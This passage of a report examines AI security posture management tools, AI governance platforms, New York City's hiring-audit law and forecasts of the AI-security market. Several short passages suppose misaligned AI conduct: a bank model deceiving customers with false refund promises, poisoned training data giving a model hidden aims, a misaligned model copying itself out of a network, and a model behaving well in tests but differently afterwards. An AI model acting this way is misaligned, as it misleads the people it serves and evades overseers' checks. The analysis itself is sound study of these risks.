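6. **Fix.** The tool recommends a repair and sends it to the team responsible. Developers can also run many of the checks before they release anything, which Microsoft offers for the files that describe how to set up cloud systems.

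### A bank's model with an open endpoint

Suppose a data scientist at a bank downloads an open-weight model, one whose files the developer has published. She fine-tunes it, which means training it further, on 40,000 old complaint letters so that it can draft replies. She puts the model behind an endpoint that needs no login so that a colleague can try it, then moves to another project and forgets about it.

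At its next scan, the tool would find a model that nobody has approved and an endpoint that accepts requests from anyone on the internet. It would also find that the software running the model has a known flaw that lets outsiders execute commands, and that the account it runs under can open the folder of letters, with their names and account numbers. Any one of these problems might wait a week, but together they form a path from the internet to the customers' data. The tool would therefore put that path near the top of its list and recommend a login, a software update and narrower permissions.

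An employee who logs in properly might still see a customer's account number in a draft, because a model can memorise passages from its training data. Orca Security warns that sensitive training data can leak in this way, through legitimate use of the service. The tool can flag the personal details in the letters, but the bank would have to remove them and retrain the model.

The tool would probably miss other faults. If someone had altered a few hundred letters before the training so that the model recommends a fraudulent investment firm, the tool could report that outsiders were able to change files in the folder. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Posture Management*, a product page, also lists model poisoning among the risks the company's tool detects. But a tool can find only the kinds of tampering it has a test for, and the altered letters would be polite, ordinary English with no malicious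 code or stray passwords.

The tool is even less useful against false answers. Wiz's guide lists misinformation as a risk of generative AI but attributes it to corrupted training data. A model trained on uncorrupted letters can still give a customer the wrong appeal deadline, even when every setting is correct. None of the functions in Wiz's launch post tests a model's answers. Berthoty places that kind of testing in a separate category, the protection of AI applications while they run.

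The tool also would not detect a model that deceives its users. If the bank's model started promising refunds that nobody will pay, its permissions would not change and no attack path would appear.

AI-SPM can, however, limit what such a model does. Microsoft's *new era of agents new era of posture* (2026) extends posture management to AI agents, describing what each agent can do and what it connects to. Help Net Security's *XM Cyber advances AI security with enhanced exposure and attack path visibility* (2026) describes a tool from the security company XM Cyber that looks for AI systems with administrator rights or with programs that could send data out of the company. If the bank takes administrator rights away from an agent that only issues refunds, the bank is safer whether the agent goes wrong because of an attacker or its own training. But the agent still needs permission to issue refunds,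 and it can misuse that permission.

### What vendors include

Orca Security defines AI-SPM as an area of cloud security that focuses on the infrastructure, models, software packages and data of AI systems. Wiz's definition is similar. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)?* adds compliance with privacy and security regulations. Gartner's 2019 description of cloud security posture management had already included compliance.

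AppOmni's *AI Security Posture Management Definition* goes further and includes detecting unusual behaviour and security threats. Palo Alto also promises on its product page to monitor AI systems for attacks and respond quickly. This is a larger change, because posture is a condition that a tool can check by scanning an account's settings every few hours, whereas detecting attacks requires watching activity as it happens. Vendors can point to NIST's definition, which includes the ability to react.

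SAFE (2026), which sells software for managing cyber risk, uses the label most broadly. Its AI-SPM covers ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and similar services that a company's employees use. It examines live activity, configuration, exposure visible from outside, compliance evidence, and contracts with AI suppliers. A bank that asked both Orca and SAFE for AI-SPM might therefore get one tool that searches its cloud for forgotten models and another that analyzes its contract with OpenAI. Both could be useful, but they do different jobs, so the bank could not compare them directly on price or accuracy.

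Berthoty found that the label had also widened over time. At first it meant finding out which models a company used and where they ran, and it later included the environments in which developers build them. Because the label is so loosely defined, estimates of the market's size depend heavily on who makes them. Cycode's *What Is AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)?* puts the market at $4.65 billion in 2024, while Gartner's August 2026 forecast of spending on securing AI has no line called AI security posture management.

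### Absorption into larger platforms

AI-SPM has mostly been offered as part of broader cloud-security products. Wiz, Orca and Palo Alto all added it to platforms they already sold, and Microsoft's *AI security posture management* describes it as a capability of the company's CSPM plan. Berthoty explains that established vendors have the advantage here because they already have access to customers' cloud accounts and scan what runs there, so looking for AI models as well is a small step. He thought newer companies such as Noma were stronger on the wider work of preparing data and managing models throughout their use.

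His poll of security leaders points the same way. In it, 76.9% said securing AI infrastructure was a concern for 2025, but this is weak evidence because the three percentages he gives for that question are exactly what a sample of 13 would produce. On a separate question, only 8.3% planned to work with a dedicated AI-security vendor, and about half answered "maybe".

Larger companies have since acquired more of these tools. Palo Alto bought Protect AI, which mainly tested models. Palo Alto had also moved its cloud-security product into a broader platform in February 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks ups the security ante with new Cortex Cloud* (2025). A year later the data-security company Varonis bought AllTrue.ai, whose software discovers AI systems and blocks unwanted behaviour as they run, according to Help Net Security's *Varonis acquires AllTrue.ai to enable safe,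 compliant AI at scale* (2026). In August 2026 Anaconda, which supplies software to data scientists, added AI security and compliance functions by buying Enkrypt AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

The largest change was at Wiz. Google had finished buying the company by March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud unveils agentic AI security strategy with Wiz integration* (2026). Wiz then introduced an "AI Application Protection Platform", or AI-APP, which Techzine's *Google Cloud expands its AI security capabilities through Wiz integration* describes as part of Google's plan for security across several clouds. Wiz, which says it coined the name AI-SPM, now sells the function under the AI-APP name, and its guide presents AI-SPM as one part of AI-APP. Google Cloud offers the function alongside its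 own AI protections.

Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole who previously worked at Gartner, expects this to continue. In an interview, *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), he predicted that most of AI-SPM would become a feature of cloud-security platforms, data-security platforms or developers' tools. He expects the surviving category to be software that decides what an agent may do, and on whose behalf, while the agent is working. He compares this with fraud detection, where separate tools became a market once buyers wanted to combine their signals and make a decision at the moment of payment. His examples of consolidation in 2026 are Cisco's purchase of Astrix, 1Password's of Apono and Check Point's move on Cyata. All three concern the identities and permissions of agents and machines, so they support his general point better than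 his forecast for AI-SPM.

*The Convergence of AI and Data Security*, a market analysis from softwareanalyst, also describes vendors combining posture management with data security, identity controls and runtime protection. A combined platform can trace longer attack paths because it has information about the data and the accounts as well as the model. However, the AI checks are harder for a buyer to judge separately because they come as one item in a large contract.

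### Evidence that the tools reduce incidents

The mistakes these tools look for do happen. Wiz's researchers found that one misconfigured access token had exposed 38 terabytes of data belonging to AI researchers at Microsoft. A tool that finds such a token before an outsider does is clearly useful.

It is much harder to show that customers suffer fewer incidents overall. As with AI TRiSM, that would require comparing similar companies with and without the tools, and counting incidents the same way in both groups, because a company that monitors its systems better will notice more incidents. Neither Wiz's launch post nor its later guide cites such a comparison. They offer a customer's praise, surveys of AI use, and examples of what can go wrong. This evidence makes a reduction plausible, but its size is unknown.

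Proofpoint, which itself sells security software, cites "a Gartner study" in its *CSPM Definition* for the claim that the older cloud tools (CSPM) can cut incidents caused by misconfiguration by 80%. That figure is about cloud settings in general, so it doesn't measure what AI-SPM achieves.

A buyer can at least test whether the tool finds what it should. Without telling the security team, the bank could put a harmless model behind an open endpoint and measure how long the tool takes to report it. It could then see whether anyone closes the endpoint, which depends on the staff as much as on the software.

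### Whether securing models is safety work

Many of a developer's safety measures depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run a copy without the developer's filters or monitoring. The thief can also train the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall it. If the model can help with serious cyberattacks or biological weapons, a theft could undo years of safety work.

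Hijacking can do harm without any theft. An attacker who takes over an agent can use all its permissions, including those to move money or delete files. An attacker who poisons a model's training data can give it aims that its developers never intended, which is misalignment by the usual definition even though an outsider caused it.

These are harms from AI systems, so work that aims to prevent them is AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition. People who prefer the narrow meaning also have reason to care about security, because a misaligned model trying to copy itself elsewhere would need much of what a thief needs, such as valid credentials and an unguarded route out of the network.

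This argument supports AI-SPM most strongly for a company that trains highly capable models and stores the weights. The bank in the example fine-tuned a model that anyone can download, so a thief would gain few new capabilities by stealing it. The valuable part is the customers' letters. If the bank rented a model from a large developer instead, the weights would never be in its cloud account, and the tool could protect only its data, access keys and permissions. The argument about hijacked agents applies more directly to the bank, because even a modest model can do damage if it has access to the payment system.

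Posture tools look for access that someone should not have, but a misaligned model can do harm with access that the bank deliberately gave it, and better security cannot remove that limit. Securing a model keeps outsiders from changing its behaviour but does not improve that behaviour. A bank that closes its open endpoint has protected the people who wrote the letters, and can fairly call that safety in the broad sense. It would still have to test the model's replies to find out whether they mislead the people who receive them.

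## AI governance platforms and compliance software

Vendors sell AI governance platforms to help companies decide which AI systems to allow and justify those decisions later. A bank, for example, may have to justify its decision to a regulator or a court. The software records a company's uses of AI, assesses the risks of each one, and documents how the company complies with laws and its own policies. Governance was the first of AI TRiSM's four layers, but Gartner now also treats these platforms as a separate market.

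### The first Magic Quadrant

According to Monitaur, Gartner published a Market Guide for AI governance platforms on 4 November 2025, with Avivah Litan among its six authors. The first Magic Quadrant for the market followed on 16 June 2026. Its companion report, *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), describes the products as designed to "centrally define, approve and enforce responsible AI policies". An older definition on Gartner's customer review site, Peer Insights (*AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings*), also mentions regulations and industry standards.

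Gartner counted more than 100 vendors that market AI governance capabilities, as Credo AI's *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant* quotes it, but rated only 13. Monitaur's *Visionary. Customer Favorite. Leader* describes these as the only companies in the world that met Gartner's requirements. The winners' announcements generally leave the requirements out. The nearest public guide is a list of eight mandatory features on Gartner Peer Insights:

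- an inventory of AI uses
- approval workflows
- a map of the data each system uses
- a library of risks and regulations
- evidence collection
- an audit trail
- connections to other software
- automatic enforcement of policies while the AI is running

IBM, ServiceNow and Truyo are Leaders, and IBM has the best position on both axes, according to OneTrust's description of the chart. Holistic AI is the only Challenger. OneTrust, Airia, ModelOp, Credo AI and Monitaur are Visionaries, and SAP, Relyance AI, Cranium AI and Saidot are Niche Players.

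The companion report scores the same 13 vendors on 13 capabilities. Most of these capabilities resemble the mandatory features, and the others include ease of implementation and tracking the business value of AI, but none measures whether a product reduces harm. Customer ratings add little evidence so far. Microsoft Purview, which is not in the Magic Quadrant, was the most-reviewed product on Gartner Peer Insights with 11 ratings, while IBM's product had two and ServiceNow's had one.

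Gartner's companion report to the Magic Quadrant, as quoted by Holistic AI, calls the market "nascent" and finds that few products meet the full needs of large companies. Credo AI, however, says a Magic Quadrant is the culmination of research into a mature market. The first description probably deserves more weight from buyers, since it comes from Gartner and doesn't flatter the vendors.

### How vendors advertised the result

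Gartner's *Content Compliance Checklist* tells vendors not to present inclusion in Gartner research as an award, to phrase any interpretation as their own opinion, and not to quote anything about a specific company or product. Vendors must also buy a reprint before showing a Gartner graphic that evaluates companies.

The rules explain the similar wording of the announcements. *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™* (Ashoori and Byrd, 2026) says that "to us" the recognition underscores the company's vision. Truyo (2026) believes that the recognition validates "both our vision and our execution". Holistic AI put more emphasis on the companion report, which ranked it first for risk and compliance. Monitaur's headline combines Gartner's "Visionary" rating with "Leader" from another analyst firm, Chartis Research.

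Trustible, a vendor outside the 13, also advertised its honourable mention from Gartner. On 17 June it announced that Gartner had "recognized" it, and it quoted Gartner's description of its product (Trustible, 2026). On 22 July it issued a second version that replaced "recognized" with "mentioned", began several statements with "in our view" and omitted Gartner's description (Trustible, 2026). Trustible gave no reason, but the changes brought the text closer to Gartner's rules. Both versions contained the same claims about the product.

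### A CV-screening tool on the platform

Suppose a bank rents recruitment software that scores every applicant's CV from 0 to 100, and the bank's recruiters interview only people who score above 70.

The platform first needs an entry for the tool in its inventory. AI tools can be hard to spot because suppliers add AI features to software that a company already uses. Holistic AI's product scans cloud accounts and code repositories for AI. Truyo's also searches web addresses and emails, and sends staff regular surveys about the AI they use. A scan of the bank's own code could easily miss a scoring feature that runs on the supplier's computers, so the survey may be more useful here. The entry lists the tool's purpose, its supplier, the data it uses and the person responsible for it.

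Trustible then gives each use of AI its own risk rating, because one model can have many uses. A language model might get a low rating for drafting interview invitations and a high one for ranking applicants. The rating depends on the information people enter. If the head of recruitment writes that the model's score only assists recruiters, when in practice nobody reads a CV that scores below 70, the tool may get a lighter review than it needs.

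The platform then matches the tool to the rules that apply to it. Three sets of rules appear in nearly every vendor's list.

| Framework | Status | What it would ask of the bank |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law, which classes recruitment tools as high-risk | Follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, keep its logs, and inform applicants |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary US guidance | Assign responsibility, describe the use and whom it affects, measure the risks, and act on the results |
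| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary international standard; companies can get a certificate | Run a management system for AI, with policies, impact assessments, internal audits and improvements |

The three overlap, so one bias test can serve as evidence for all of them. OneTrust (2026) describes its product as turning such laws and standards into controls that staff can apply day to day. For the CV tool, a control might be a rule that a recruiter reads every CV scoring between 60 and 70.

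The platform sends the proposal to the legal, personnel and risk departments for approval, and records who agreed and on what conditions. Trustible advertises that its customers approve four times as many AI uses and get through the first stage of review ten times faster. Faster review is a benefit if proposals used to sit unread. But the figures don't include how many proposals reviewers rejected or changed, which would be more informative about harm.

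To collect evidence, the platform puts the supplier's documents, the bias test results and the approvals in one file. It can import the test results from another product instead of running the test itself, and after launch it can also import warnings. OneTrust's product shows drift, a gradual change in how a model performs, alongside the policy it may affect. Holistic AI's design uses one set of software agents to monitor AI systems and another to intervene when a system crosses a limit the company has set.

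Vendors disagree about how much this last stage matters. Gartner makes enforcement during operation a mandatory feature, but Trustible's chief technology officer, Andrew Gamino-Cheong, says the challenge of governance "isn't about monitoring models in production" but about how companies decide which AI to use and under what conditions. With the CV tool, a good decision at the start could prevent the most harm, because applicants it wrongly rejects may never find out and complain. But the bank would still need monitoring to notice if a later version of the tool scored people differently.

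### Gartner's survey of 360 organisations

The most prominent evidence that AI governance platforms work is a survey of 360 organisations conducted in the second quarter of 2025. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) reports that organisations that had deployed a platform were 3.4 times more likely to achieve high effectiveness in AI governance.

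Gartner's release gives the ratio without the percentages behind it. The ratio would be 3.4 if 68% of platform users and 20% of other companies were highly effective, but also if the figures were 6.8% and 2%. In the second case, about 93% of platform users would still fall short of the standard. The release also doesn't describe how the survey measured effectiveness. If managers rated their own companies, those who had just paid for a platform had a reason to give high ratings. If a high rating required a complete inventory and documented approvals, the finding would be partly circular, because the software produces both.

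Good management may explain the difference, as it may for the survey that Gartner cited in October 2022. The 2025 survey came months before the Market Guide, so respondents may have had different ideas of what counted as an AI governance platform.

The correlation is still some evidence in the platforms' favor. If they were useless, or were mostly bought by companies wanting a substitute for real governance, one might expect no difference or a negative one. But a test of whether the platforms reduce harm would have to measure something other than governance. For the CV tool, it might count the rejected applicants whom an experienced recruiter would have interviewed.

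### New York City's audit law

New York City provides better evidence on whether compliance reduces harm, because its law makes some audit results public. Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

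The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the bank's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under US regulators' four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The city requires the calculation but sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply with this law, though it might be breaking others.

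In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools. Others could decide that the law did not apply to them, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation,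 in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Withholding an audit would make sense as a legal strategy, because the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

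Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) later collected 116 audits, all they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the collection was larger and each audit contains many ratios, only one of which has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be counted.

A more serious problem was missing data, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the impact ratios. For example, if another 50 people applied to the bank without stating their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, it would have selected 40 of 150 women and the ratio would fall to about 0.53. If it selected all 50, it would have selected 90 of 150 and the ratio would rise to 1.2. Across the audits that disclosed enough information,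 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst-case assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits gave little information about the real tools. One type used made-up applicants with scores from a random-number generator. One auditor awarded "passes" even where it lacked data on most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Holistic AI, which Gartner ranked first for risk and compliance, was one of the two most common auditors, with 20% of the reports. *Null Compliance* notes that Holistic AI's audit for the property company Lendlease gave no impact ratios by race. Gartner ranked the company's platform and not its audits, so a buyer can infer little about the audits from the ranking.

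Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's hotline sent 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the wrong place. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same material. The city agreed to carry out most of the recommendations.

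*Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't know whether the law reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor. The evidence is also limited because the students' sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and they searched only a few months after enforcement began. It does show that employers, auditors and officials can all do compliance work for years without anyone learning whether applicants are better off.

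A governance platform would have fixed some of the faults. For example, 86% of the audits omitted the date when the employer first used the tool, which an inventory would normally contain. But software can't make an employer publish a bad result, and it may follow the law's limits closely. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe how their auditing company, Eticas, adapted its broader method for measuring bias to the law's specific requirements. That probably makes the product more useful to an employer, but the test can then omit any group that the law omits.

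### What records make possible

The best argument for compliance software is that nobody can hold a company responsible for a decision that left no record. If a bank's hiring tool rejects a woman, she needs to know that it scored her, which version it was, and what information it used. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for recording the claims that AI agents make, argues that applicants and auditors need evidence about each candidate to contest a decision. Overall selection rates would not help her much, because a tool that selects men and women at equal rates can still misread her CV.

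The New York evidence both supports this argument and shows its limits. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems because employers had published something to check. Where employers disclosed nothing, the city had trouble identifying violations, according to the Comptroller's newsletter (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). Gerchick and colleagues, among the law's strongest critics, want more records: a public archive of all audits, a standard format, and a ban on overwriting old results.

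Records also help a company that wants to do better. If a supplier admits that one version of its model misreads foreign qualifications, a bank with a good inventory can find every department that uses that version and switch the model off the same day. Without an inventory, the bank would have to email its departments to ask who uses it, and could miss some.

But the records have to be complete, and someone with the power to act has to see them. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) points out that organisations do not always have to disclose audit reports, and that the EU AI Act relies mostly on companies to regulate themselves. New York City also relies on self-reporting, and a state audit in August 2026 criticised it for depending on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*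 (2024) notes that Local Law 144 leaves auditors to work out what access they need to a tool and what evidence to collect.

A company's lawyers may also prefer to keep the records private. DLA Piper advises employers to list their hiring tools and document their compliance, but also to consider having outside lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, which can prevent opponents in a lawsuit from obtaining the findings. Applicants benefit if the employer fixes the faults it finds this way, but if it does nothing, they may never learn that it knew about them.

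Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition depends on purpose, so a governance platform can be part of AI safety if a company uses it to find and correct harmful decisions, but not if the company only wants to pass an inspection. Gartner's case for buying these platforms is mostly about the buyer's interests. Gartner advises companies to weigh the business value of AI against risks that are unlawful or could damage their reputation, and projects that effective governance technology could cut regulatory expenses by 20%.

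Compliance software does less to address misalignment. Suppose the supplier trained the CV tool to predict whom recruiters would choose, and it learned to mark down anyone with a gap in employment. The tool would then copy the recruiters' habits, when the bank wanted it to find good employees. *Pramana* cites research by Fuller and colleagues that applicant-tracking systems use such signs to screen out about 27 million qualified US workers, including carers, veterans and people with disabilities. Monitoring results by sex might reveal part of the problem, since more women than men take time off to care for relatives. Local Law 144 does not require a test for disability bias, so a file could meet all its requirements and still miss the rest of the problem.

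A model that behaved well in tests and differently afterwards would be even harder to detect, because the platform's records would correctly show that it had passed. Investigators could use the approval history later, but only monitoring the model's actual decisions could catch the problem at the time. Credo AI similarly describes its own governance work as covering inventory, policies, approvals and evidence, and leaves the inspection of live traffic to security tools.

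### Laws that create demand and postpone it

Vendors openly say that regulation drives their sales. Trustible writes that regulatory pressure is "accelerating procurement", and Gartner, which expects companies to spend $492 million on the platforms in 2026, attributes the growth to new laws. Criticism of a law can also help sales. After the Comptroller's report, Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, told employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. They wrote for DCI Consulting Group, which shares first place with Holistic AI among the auditors in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

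A legislature can also reduce demand for compliance software. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and vendors had built their products around them. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI inside regulated products such as machinery to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

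The 16-month delay to the AI Act's timetable did not change how a Frankfurt bank's CV tool scored applicants on 3 August, but it removed the bank's legal reason to document the tool by that date. The bank still had to obey European laws on discrimination and data protection, and a careful bank might use the extra time to prepare. But a bank that wanted the platform only for the AI Act could now postpone buying it, which would also delay any protection the software would have given applicants.

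Governments can create demand without passing a law. In early December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements voluntary commitments from September. Six companies are a small market, and they need people who can examine the most capable models, a very different job from cataloguing a bank's recruitment software. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so, as in New York, the duty to have an audit will come before an agreed standard for passing one.

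## How market size depends on the category's edges

A market's size is what customers pay in a year for the products that an analyst places in a category. An analyst who moves the category's edges can therefore change the market's size by hundreds of millions of dollars, even if customers keep buying the same software. In February 2026, Gartner expected companies to spend $492 million on AI governance that year. In August, it put their spending on AI governance platforms for the same year at $275 million.

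### Gartner's forecast for securing AI

The August figure is one line of a spending forecast for "securing AI", the market for software that protects a company's AI systems and controls how people use them. Amounts are in millions of US dollars.

| Segment | 2026 | Growth in 2026 | Share of 2026 total | 2027 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 82.1% | 18% | 851 | 67.5% |
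| AI usage control | 433 | 86.6% | 15% | 749 | 73.0% |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 77.4% | 10% | 462 | 68.0% |
| AI gateway | 251 | 80.6% | 9% | 429 | 70.9% |
| Other securing AI | 1,368 | 83.9% | 48% | 2,292 | 67.5% |
| Total | 2,835 | 83.0% | 100% | 4,783 | 68.7% |

Gartner doesn't define the segments in its press release, but most of the names have a usual meaning. AI application security protects AI software that a company builds, such as a bank's customer chatbot. Usage control limits which outside AI services the bank's staff can use and what they can type into them. A gateway sits between the bank's software and the models it calls, so the bank can log, limit or block requests.

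Gartner calls these three and governance platforms the "four main areas" of the market and expects AI application security to remain the largest category in 2027, which is true only if the fifth line, "Other securing AI", is excluded. That line makes up about 48% of the total in both years, and in 2027 it is 2.7 times as large as AI application security.

The public release does not explain what this residual line, the largest in the table, contains. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported it as a fifth category, also without explanation. The answer may be in a paid Gartner analysis, *Forecasting the $16.4 Billion Opportunity in Securing AI*, which is mentioned in Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade* (2026). The blog post, which draws on Gartner's paid data, adds that Gartner counts securing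 AI within "other security software", another residual category, worth $18.3 billion in 2026.

The position of the $1,368 million line in the table suggests that it covers software, not consulting. It might include tools that test models for weaknesses, tools that manage the identities of AI agents, or AI security posture management (AI-SPM), which looks for insecure settings and access. None of these has its own line, and any one of them could account for most of the $1,368 million or none of it, so readers can't use the table to find out how much companies spend on, say, supervising agents.

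The total is at least consistent with Gartner's other forecasts. Dividing $2,835 million by 1.83 to remove the year's growth gives about $1,550 million for 2025. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $5.95 trillion AI forecast puts the chatbot era* (2026) reports that Gartner's July forecast of all AI spending included $1.5 billion for that year, rising to $16.4 billion in 2030.

### Three figures for AI governance

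According to Trustible, Gartner has also forecast that the market for AI governance platforms will grow from $65 million in 2024 to more than $1.4 billion in 2030, or 67.5% a year. At that rate, the market would be about $182 million in 2026 (65 × 1.675²), which is lower than the $492 million figure and a third less than Gartner's August figure of $275 million.

These two may not conflict. A compound annual growth rate is the constant rate that would lead from the first value to the last, so the $182 million is only a point on a smoothed curve, and new markets rarely grow at a constant rate. The August table implies sales of about $155 million in 2025, $275 million in 2026 and $462 million in 2027. Growth of about 45% a year from there would reach $1.4 billion in 2030. A single forecast with fast early growth could therefore contain both Trustible's endpoints and the August figures.

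The $492 million figure is harder to explain. Gartner's release now describes it as spending on "AI governance", but *AI Governance Platforms Market Set to Exceed $1 Billion by 2030* (2026), a report from the same day, uses "AI data governance", as does IT-Online's reprint of the release. Gartner may have changed the wording after publication. Data governance usually means controlling who may use which data and checking its quality. If the February figure includes software for that, it should be higher than a figure for governance platforms alone.

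Another possible explanation is that Gartner counts some governance spending outside securing AI. It does so in its July forecast, which, according to Software Strategies Blog, has a separate line for "AI observability and governance". (Observability software tracks how a system behaves in operation.) But that line reaches $3.9 billion in 2030, and in February Gartner said only that AI governance spending would pass $1 billion by then, so the two figures probably don't cover the same spending.

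Gartner could also have lowered its forecast between February and August, but a difference in scope seems more likely. An older post on the same blog gives $2.8 billion for securing AI, from Gartner's December 2025 forecast. The post dates the figure to 2025, but it matches Gartner's August total for 2026, so the blog probably misdated it by a year. If so, the total barely changed between December and August, and increases in other lines would have had to offset a $217 million cut in governance platforms. Gartner has not published a reconciliation, so nobody outside the firm can say how much of the gap a difference in scope explains.

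The February release is also imprecise about its other main figure. The headline refers to a billion-dollar market for AI governance platforms, the first paragraph to $1 billion in "total compliance spend", and the second to more than $1 billion of spending on AI governance. Compliance normally requires lawyers, auditors and staff time as well as software, so these should be three different amounts.

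### Estimates from other firms

The gaps are much wider between firms. For AI governance in 2024, the forecast that Trustible attributes to Gartner gives $65 million, Global Market Insights' *AI Governance Market Opportunity, Growth Drivers, Industry Trend Analysis, and Forecast* gives $197.9 million, and MarketsandMarkets' *AI Governance Market* (2025) gives $890.6 million. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* predicts $15.8 billion in 2030, which implies about $3.3 billion in 2024 at 30% annual growth. The highest estimate is about 50 times the lowest.

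Scope explains part of this. MarketsandMarkets includes data privacy tools and the software that engineers use to deploy and maintain models, as well as complete governance platforms. A bank's purchase of a privacy tool in 2024 would count toward MarketsandMarkets' total but probably not Gartner's. Forrester's figure is the hardest to explain, because it covers only off-the-shelf governance software, yet by 2030 it almost equals Gartner's $16.4 billion for all of securing AI. Forrester must either count much that Gartner does not or expect far higher sales of the same products, but it is unclear which from its public summary.

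For AI TRiSM, Gartner's umbrella label, the estimates look much closer. MarketsandMarkets (2026) expects a market of $3.09 billion in 2026. Technavio forecasts that the market will grow by $4.29 billion between 2024 and 2029, at 26.4% a year, which implies about $1.9 billion in 2024 and $3.08 billion in 2026. Gartner's total for securing AI in 2026 is slightly lower, at $2.84 billion.

The closeness to Gartner's figure is probably a coincidence. MarketsandMarkets lists Accenture, Deloitte, PwC and EY among the top companies in the market. These firms mostly sell advice, so its estimate probably includes consulting, whereas Gartner's falls within a software category. The forecasts also grow at very different rates. MarketsandMarkets' figure for 2025, $2.23 billion, is 44% above Gartner's, but its growth rate implies about $8.9 billion for 2030, little more than half of Gartner's $16.4 billion.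 The forecasts cross soon after 2026. SecurityWorldMarket's *Market for securing AI set to balloon to $11.61 billion by 2031* nevertheless put Gartner's newer label on MarketsandMarkets' forecast for AI TRiSM, and a reader who sees both forecasts might take them for independent estimates of one market.

### The $4.65 billion estimate for AI-SPM

Cycode, which sells security software for developers, estimates the AI-SPM market at $4.65 billion in 2024. That is three times what Gartner's growth rate implies for the entire market for securing AI in 2025.

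Cycode gives no source for the figure, and no published market report seems to contain it. The same sentence on its page also cites Forrester's $15.8 billion, so a reader might credit Forrester with both numbers, but Forrester was forecasting governance software. The nearest published estimate is in Virtue Market Research's *AI Security Posture Management Market Research Report*, which estimates the market at $5.92 billion in 2025, with growth of 10.4% a year. At that rate, the market would have been worth about $5.4 billion in 2024, not Cycode's $4.65 billion.

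The timing also makes the figure doubtful. The first products called AI-SPM appeared only in late 2023, so customers would have had to spend $4.65 billion on them almost at once. Gartner's forecast implies that customers spent about $4.8 billion in 2025 on cloud security posture management, a much older market.

Bundling could produce a number this large. Suppose a bank pays $1 million a year for a cloud-security platform with ten functions, one of which is AI-SPM. An analyst could count the whole $1 million because the platform includes AI-SPM, a tenth of it, or nothing because the bank paid no extra for the function. Virtue Market Research acknowledges that bundling makes revenue hard to attribute and that double counting occurs where security and compliance budgets overlap, but says its own market boundaries limit the problem. MarketsandMarkets' *Security Posture Management (SPM) Market*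 values all posture management at $26.64 billion in 2025, divided among tools for cloud systems, online software, identities, data and applications. It has no separate category for AI, so any AI-SPM revenue is presumably counted in one of the others.

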